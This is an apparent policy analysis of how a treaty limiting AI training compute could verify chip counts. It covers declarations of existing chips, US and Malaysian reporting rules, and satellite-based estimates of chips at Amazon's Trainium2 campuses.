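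### Why a treaty needs a complete count

An investigator can detect smuggling by checking a small sample of registered chips. If an exporter sends 10,000 registered chips to a foreign data centre and the operator secretly resells 1,000 of them, an inspector who picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector does not need to know how many chips exist elsewhere.

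A treaty inspector would learn very little from the same sample. If Google declared 1 million TPUs but had 1.1 million, all 30 chosen from the declared list could be where Google said they were. The violation would be the other 100,000, which could not be sampled because they are not on the list.

How much it matters that some computing power is left out also depends on the purpose of the oversight. An anti-smuggling programme that catches most diverted chips is useful even if some get through, because it makes smuggling slower and more expensive. Under an agreement that limits training, the undeclared chips could all be used for the same forbidden project. Google had almost 4 million H100e of TPUs at the end of 2025, so a registry that covered 99 per cent of that computing power would miss about 40,000 H100e.

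Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors must monitor every group of chips with enough computing power to break the agreement. That threshold can fall as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, so an unmonitored group that was once harmless can become large enough for a violation. Scher and Thiergart add that small sites may not be safe to ignore, since several with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one training run.

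A treaty registry therefore needs to include custom chips, although an export registry does not. BIS can catch a smuggler in Malaysia without tracking Google's TPUs in Iowa. But a treaty registry that omitted TPUs would miss most of the computing power of Google, which owns more than any other company. China would have little reason to accept American limits under such a registry, and the United States would likewise object to a Chinese declaration that omitted Huawei's chips.

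### Declaring the chips that already exist

Factory tracking cannot register chips that left the factory before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most of these chips to be registered when countries join an agreement and declare them. Inspectors would then look for undeclared chips. If factories were effectively monitored from then on, inspectors would only have to search for old chips, because no new ones could reach a hidden site.

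Inspectors can start with public information. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and almost 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Far fewer chips have a known location, since Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the total.

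A declaration by Google would not be easy to check, even though its chips are among those with a known owner. The confidence interval for its TPUs runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e. If Google had 4.5 million and declared 3.1 million, it would be leaving out 1.4 million H100e, or about 600,000 Ironwoods, and its figure would still be consistent with the best outside estimate. Inspectors would have to compare the declaration with records from TSMC, Broadcom and the packaging companies, after subtracting the chips that Google could show it had scrapped. They would also have to visit data centres and count the chips there.

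Once inspectors had confirmed a chip, they would need a way to recognise it again. They could record serial numbers, seal the racks and install cameras to make sure declared chips stayed in place. Scher and Thiergart also discuss a secure processor that engineers might add to existing chips to monitor what the chips do. They think one such design could be ready in under two years. Engineers would need Google's help to adapt it for TPUs, which use Google's own boards and connections.

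Chips made before a registry starts become a smaller share of the total each year. If annual additions keep growing by 2.5 times, companies will install about 32 million H100e in 2026 and 80 million in 2027, and the 20 million that existed at the end of 2025 will be about 15 per cent of the total by the end of 2027. A factory registry started in January 2026 would have covered the other 85 per cent by then, without relying on anyone's declaration. Each year of delay adds chips that inspectors will have to find and count in the buildings where they are installed.

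## Reporting by operators and observation of sites

An inspector who wants to count the chips in a building can ask the company that runs it or estimate the number from outside. Neither method depends on a sale or export. The United States briefly required reporting that covered hyperscalers' own chips, but dropped the requirement in January 2025. Outside observation continues, and Epoch AI has used it to locate about a million of Amazon's chips at two campuses.

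### The American duty to report clusters

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to disclose each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Possession was enough, so the duty covered custom chips without mentioning them. Google possesses a cluster of TPUs in Iowa whether it bought them from Broadcom or ordered the wafers itself. The threshold was also a rate of computing, which applies to any maker's chip. Until Commerce set its own limits, the duty applied to machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The number of chips needed to reach that limit is:

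chips = 10^20 ÷ peak operations per second of one chip

DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order did not specify a bit length. The omission matters because peak rates roughly halve when the bit length doubles.

| Chip | Chips needed, 8-bit rate | Chips needed, 16-bit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 50,500 | 101,000 |
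| Google Ironwood | 21,700 | 43,300 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 77,000 | 150,000 |
| Meta MTIA (2024) | 282,000 | 565,000 |

These are large clusters. At Epoch AI's median price, 21,700 Ironwood modules cost about $260 million. At 8-bit precision, the limit is about 67 times the computing power that a foreign data centre can now provide to Chinese companies before BIS requires a licence.

Amazon's two Project Rainier campuses would both have exceeded the threshold at either bit length. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, measured at 8 bits, the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about nine times the threshold and the one in Madison, Mississippi, about four times. Meta has "hundreds of thousands" of MTIAs of all generations, so reaching the threshold with MTIAs alone would have required putting much or all of them in one place. But the order added up all the machines in a cluster, so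 MTIAs connected to enough Nvidia chips would have counted.

BIS proposed a permanent version in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, companies would have emailed BIS about any cluster above the threshold that they planned to acquire or build in the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS raised the threshold's connection speed to 300 gigabits per second and excluded the higher rates that makers advertise for data with many zeros, but it still didn't specify a bit length.

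BIS also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. Under the order, a company with 15,000 Ironwoods and nothing else at each of twenty sites would have had no cluster to report. The BIS proposal would have required the company to count all 300,000 chips together if fast enough connections joined the sites.

The proposal had weaknesses as a way of counting chips. A cluster's total operations per second doesn't show how many chips it has or who designed them, so BIS would have had to ask in its follow-up questions. The reporting duty covered American companies and their foreign branches, but it was less clear whether it covered a data centre owned by a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary. The quarterly notices concerned new clusters. For existing ones, BIS had a mandatory survey from January 2024, but it had sent that survey only to companies it had identified as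 developing or planning to develop large AI models.

Reporting would have taken companies little time. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The Defense Production Act, the law BIS relied on, prohibits publication of the answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. The reports would therefore have been available to the US government but not to outside analysts or a foreign inspector.

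The 2023 order also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a very large model on their machines. Such a rule could have covered a Chinese company renting TPUs in Iowa, which the remote-access rule of November 2026 does not cover.

### What remains of the duty

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS finalized its rule. As of late 2026, operators appear to have no general federal duty to report computing clusters in the United States. The closest equivalent is the monthly report that BIS now requires on advanced chips going to American-owned companies in five countries. BIS can add countries and is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Adding countries would extend the reporting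 to more of the hyperscalers' foreign sites, but not to their sites in the United States.

A confidential survey is harder to rule out. Revoking the order did not repeal the Defense Production Act, and if BIS used the act to question the hyperscalers again, it would not have to publish their answers. The lack of published figures therefore doesn't show whether the government has counted the chips.

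### Malaysia's planned disclosures

Malaysia is preparing its own reporting requirement, mainly because it suspects that some AI chips pass through the country on their way elsewhere. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government also wants to know where each data centre is and which operators and hyperscalers are behind it. It had approved 117 projects, of which 55 were operating. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later shipped them out.

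The duty may not cover custom chips. Johari later clarified that it "will only apply to GPUs that are subject to US export controls", according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Ironwood, Trainium2, Maia 200 and the 2024 MTIA are all subject to those controls, but none is strictly a GPU. Johari may have used "GPU" loosely to mean any AI chip. Another report of his announcement, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), describes the plan as monitoring "high-performance chips". The Digital Ministry does not expect to present the bill to parliament until 2027, so its drafters can still make the scope clear, for instance by referring to the US control category. If they keep the minister's wording and a court reads it literally, the operator of a data centre full of TPUs could report having imported no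 GPUs.

Using imports as the trigger would suit custom chips well, because a TPU made in Taiwan has to cross the Malaysian border to reach a data centre there, even if Google owns both the chip and the building. But a count of imports becomes wrong once someone ships the chips out again, and the government is worried about such re-exports.

On 1 December Johari told Malaysia's parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Imports normally go through customs, so his complaint suggests that a government can't learn from ordinary customs records who has AI chips. The list would not help with custom chips either, such as the TPUs Google sends to its own data centres, because Nvidia doesn't sell them. BIS should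 have better information on new shipments of that kind, because the monthly reports cover Malaysia.

Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients. He added that colocation companies, which provide the building and power while tenants bring the machines, may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity. A reporting duty on building operators could therefore miss a hyperscaler's chips in rented space, unless tenants also had to report. A hyperscaler that operates its own building can readily count its hardware.

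### From cooling equipment to a chip count

Malaysia hopes to compare the declared chips with each site's electricity use. Outside analysts make a similar calculation in the other direction, starting with the power supply and working towards the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers sites with custom chips as well as those with GPUs. The method has four steps:

1. Analysts find the site in satellite or aerial images and consult construction permits.
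2. They identify and measure the cooling equipment, such as chillers and cooling towers. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the site can use.
3. They divide this facility power by about 1.3, the typical ratio given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, to get the power available to the computing equipment, or IT power.
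4. They divide the IT power by the power needed for one chip and its share of the server and network.

Each kind of evidence has gaps that another can help fill. Some cooling systems can't be seen clearly from outside, though Epoch AI says this is rare at modern AI sites. Images may not show how many more buildings the owner plans, but permits can help. Thermal drone images help show when a building has started running.

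Epoch AI used land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of the cooling equipment to estimate that Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, draws about 691 megawatts, TechSpot reports. Assuming the site's total power is 1.3 times its IT power, about 530 megawatts goes to IT equipment. The maps, permits and images would not show how much of that goes to Meta's MTIA chips and how much to Nvidia's.

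### One power budget, several chip counts

Suppose that images show a site with 130 megawatts of facility power, which means 100 megawatts of IT power. If the accelerators use 60 per cent of the IT power and the processors, memory, storage and network use the rest, the estimated number of chips depends on which chip the analyst assumes is inside.

| Chip assumed | Power per chip | Number of chips | H100e |
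|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 watts | 86,000 | 86,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,000 watts | 60,000 | 136,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 watts (assumed) | 120,000 | 80,000 |

The Nvidia power ratings come from Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, but the Trainium2 figure is only a plausible value for illustration. An analyst who mistook a Trainium2 site for a B200 site would report half the true number of chips and overstate the site's computing power by 70 per cent.

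Computing power per megawatt depends on a chip's generation as well as its designer. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) covers a data centre in Nebraska that Epoch believes contains four types of TPU, from the v5e to Ironwood. Epoch estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100e of computing power, or about 840 H100e per megawatt. By the third quarter of 2028, it expects IT power to rise by two-thirds, to 395 megawatts, and computing power to rise by a factor of 4.5, to 904,000 H100e, or almost 2,300 per megawatt. If Google replaced old TPUs with new ones in an existing building, the site could gain a lot of computing power with little visible change to its cooling.

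Measuring a site's electricity use instead of its cooling capacity doesn't give an accurate chip count either. Tom's Hardware considers it "virtually impossible" to determine the number of accelerators accurately from power consumption alone, because chips often use less than their rated power and other equipment varies from site to site. Some chips may also be in storage awaiting installation. Electricity data is more useful for detecting large discrepancies. If an operator declared 100,000 H100s but the site never drew more than 10 megawatts, most of the chips would have to be switched off or somewhere else.

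### New Carlisle and Madison

Amazon's two Rainier campuses are the best public example of the method applied to a custom chip.

| Campus | Epoch AI's estimate, end of 2025 | 90 per cent interval | Amazon's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 714,000 Trainium2 | 500,000 to 1 million | "Nearly" 500,000 by October 2025; 1 million planned by the end of the year |
| Madison, Mississippi | 320,000 Trainium2 | 190,000 to 540,000 | No count |

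The upper end of the interval is twice the lower end for New Carlisle and almost three times for Madison. Epoch AI attributes New Carlisle's narrower interval to Amazon's statements, and the ends of that interval match the two numbers Amazon gave. With the same percentage errors as Madison, New Carlisle's interval would run from about 420,000 to 1.2 million. The New Carlisle estimate is more precise partly because it relies on Amazon's own statements, which makes it less useful for checking Amazon.

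Amazon's later total of 1.4 million chips can partly check the site estimates. The two campuses cannot both be at the top of their intervals, because together they would have 1.54 million chips, more than the whole fleet. If both were at the bottom, they would have 690,000, about half the fleet. The site estimates fit Amazon's total, but they would also have fitted a noticeably different one.

The timing is harder to reconcile. Epoch AI estimates that the two campuses already had 750,000 chips by the middle of 2025. If that is right and New Carlisle had fewer than 500,000 in October, Madison must have had more than 250,000 several months earlier, which is most of its estimated total for the end of the year. That is possible, but Epoch AI may also have assumed that Amazon filled its buildings sooner than it did. Cooling equipment shows how much hardware a building can support, but the chips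 may arrive later.

Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site in the world to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026*. Outsiders can't easily work out why the two differ, because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it. Epoch AI publishes its methodology, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that it doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. A foreign inspector repeating Epoch AI's estimate would have to develop part of the method.

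The inspector could still buy satellite images without permission from Amazon or the US government. This makes observation useful for finding large sites that a company has not declared, though it is much less useful for finding smaller ones.

### Is it enough to ask?

For domestic reporting, BIS made its 2024 survey mandatory and then proposed compulsory quarterly reports. One view is that the United States doesn't need a formal system, because a few well-known companies own most of the chips and officials can simply ask them. BIS's estimate that no more than 15 companies are above its thresholds supports the claim that ownership is concentrated, but BIS did not accept that simply asking those companies would be enough.

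The number of companies to ask is also growing. Now that Google sells TPUs, a buyer or a financing vehicle could own a cluster above the old threshold. The hyperscalers would still be easy to identify, but a list of them would no longer cover every large cluster of custom chips.

The opposing view is that voluntary figures are selective, late and impossible to check. Epoch AI does not argue for a reporting duty, but its experience supports part of this view. It says companies rarely disclose how many Nvidia chips they buy. Meta was an exception. In January 2024 it said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year and end the year with computing power equal to 600,000 of them, but it never confirmed whether it had done so. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chips from the operating capacity of xAI's data centres. Tom's Hardware, discussing Malaysia, similarly argues that reliable verification would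 need physical inventories or a way to track individual processors.

Amazon's disclosure in February 2026 corrected Epoch AI's overestimate of the Trainium2 fleet. Amazon evidently had the number and could publish it with almost no difficulty. A government that asked privately would presumably get more detail.

The disclosure was also selective. Amazon gave a total for Trainium2 at a time when it could report that customers had reserved all of the chips, but it gave no totals for its other chips and no locations. A regulator would need that information, though investors may not.

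The Trainium2 total came out about five weeks after the end of 2025, which is quick for corporate reporting. But Amazon had launched the chip in late 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that it had received about 750,000 of them by the middle of 2025, more than half the eventual total. There was no official figure for the fleet during that period. BIS's proposed system would have required notice of a cluster the size of New Carlisle before Amazon built it.

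Analysts can check Amazon's figure, but only roughly. It agrees with the manufacturing estimates, and the two campuses could account for most of the chips. Analysts would have had good reason to doubt a claim of 5 million, but they could not have distinguished 1.4 million from 1.2 million.

An agreement that limited computing power would also change Amazon's incentives. A company speaking to investors wants its chip business to look large, although it risks legal trouble if it misleads them. Under the agreement, the same company might want its fleet to look small. If New Carlisle had 714,000 chips and Amazon declared 500,000, the declared figure would still be within Epoch AI's interval. The 214,000 undeclared chips would equal about 143,000 H100e, almost three times the size at which the 2023 order required companies to report a cluster.
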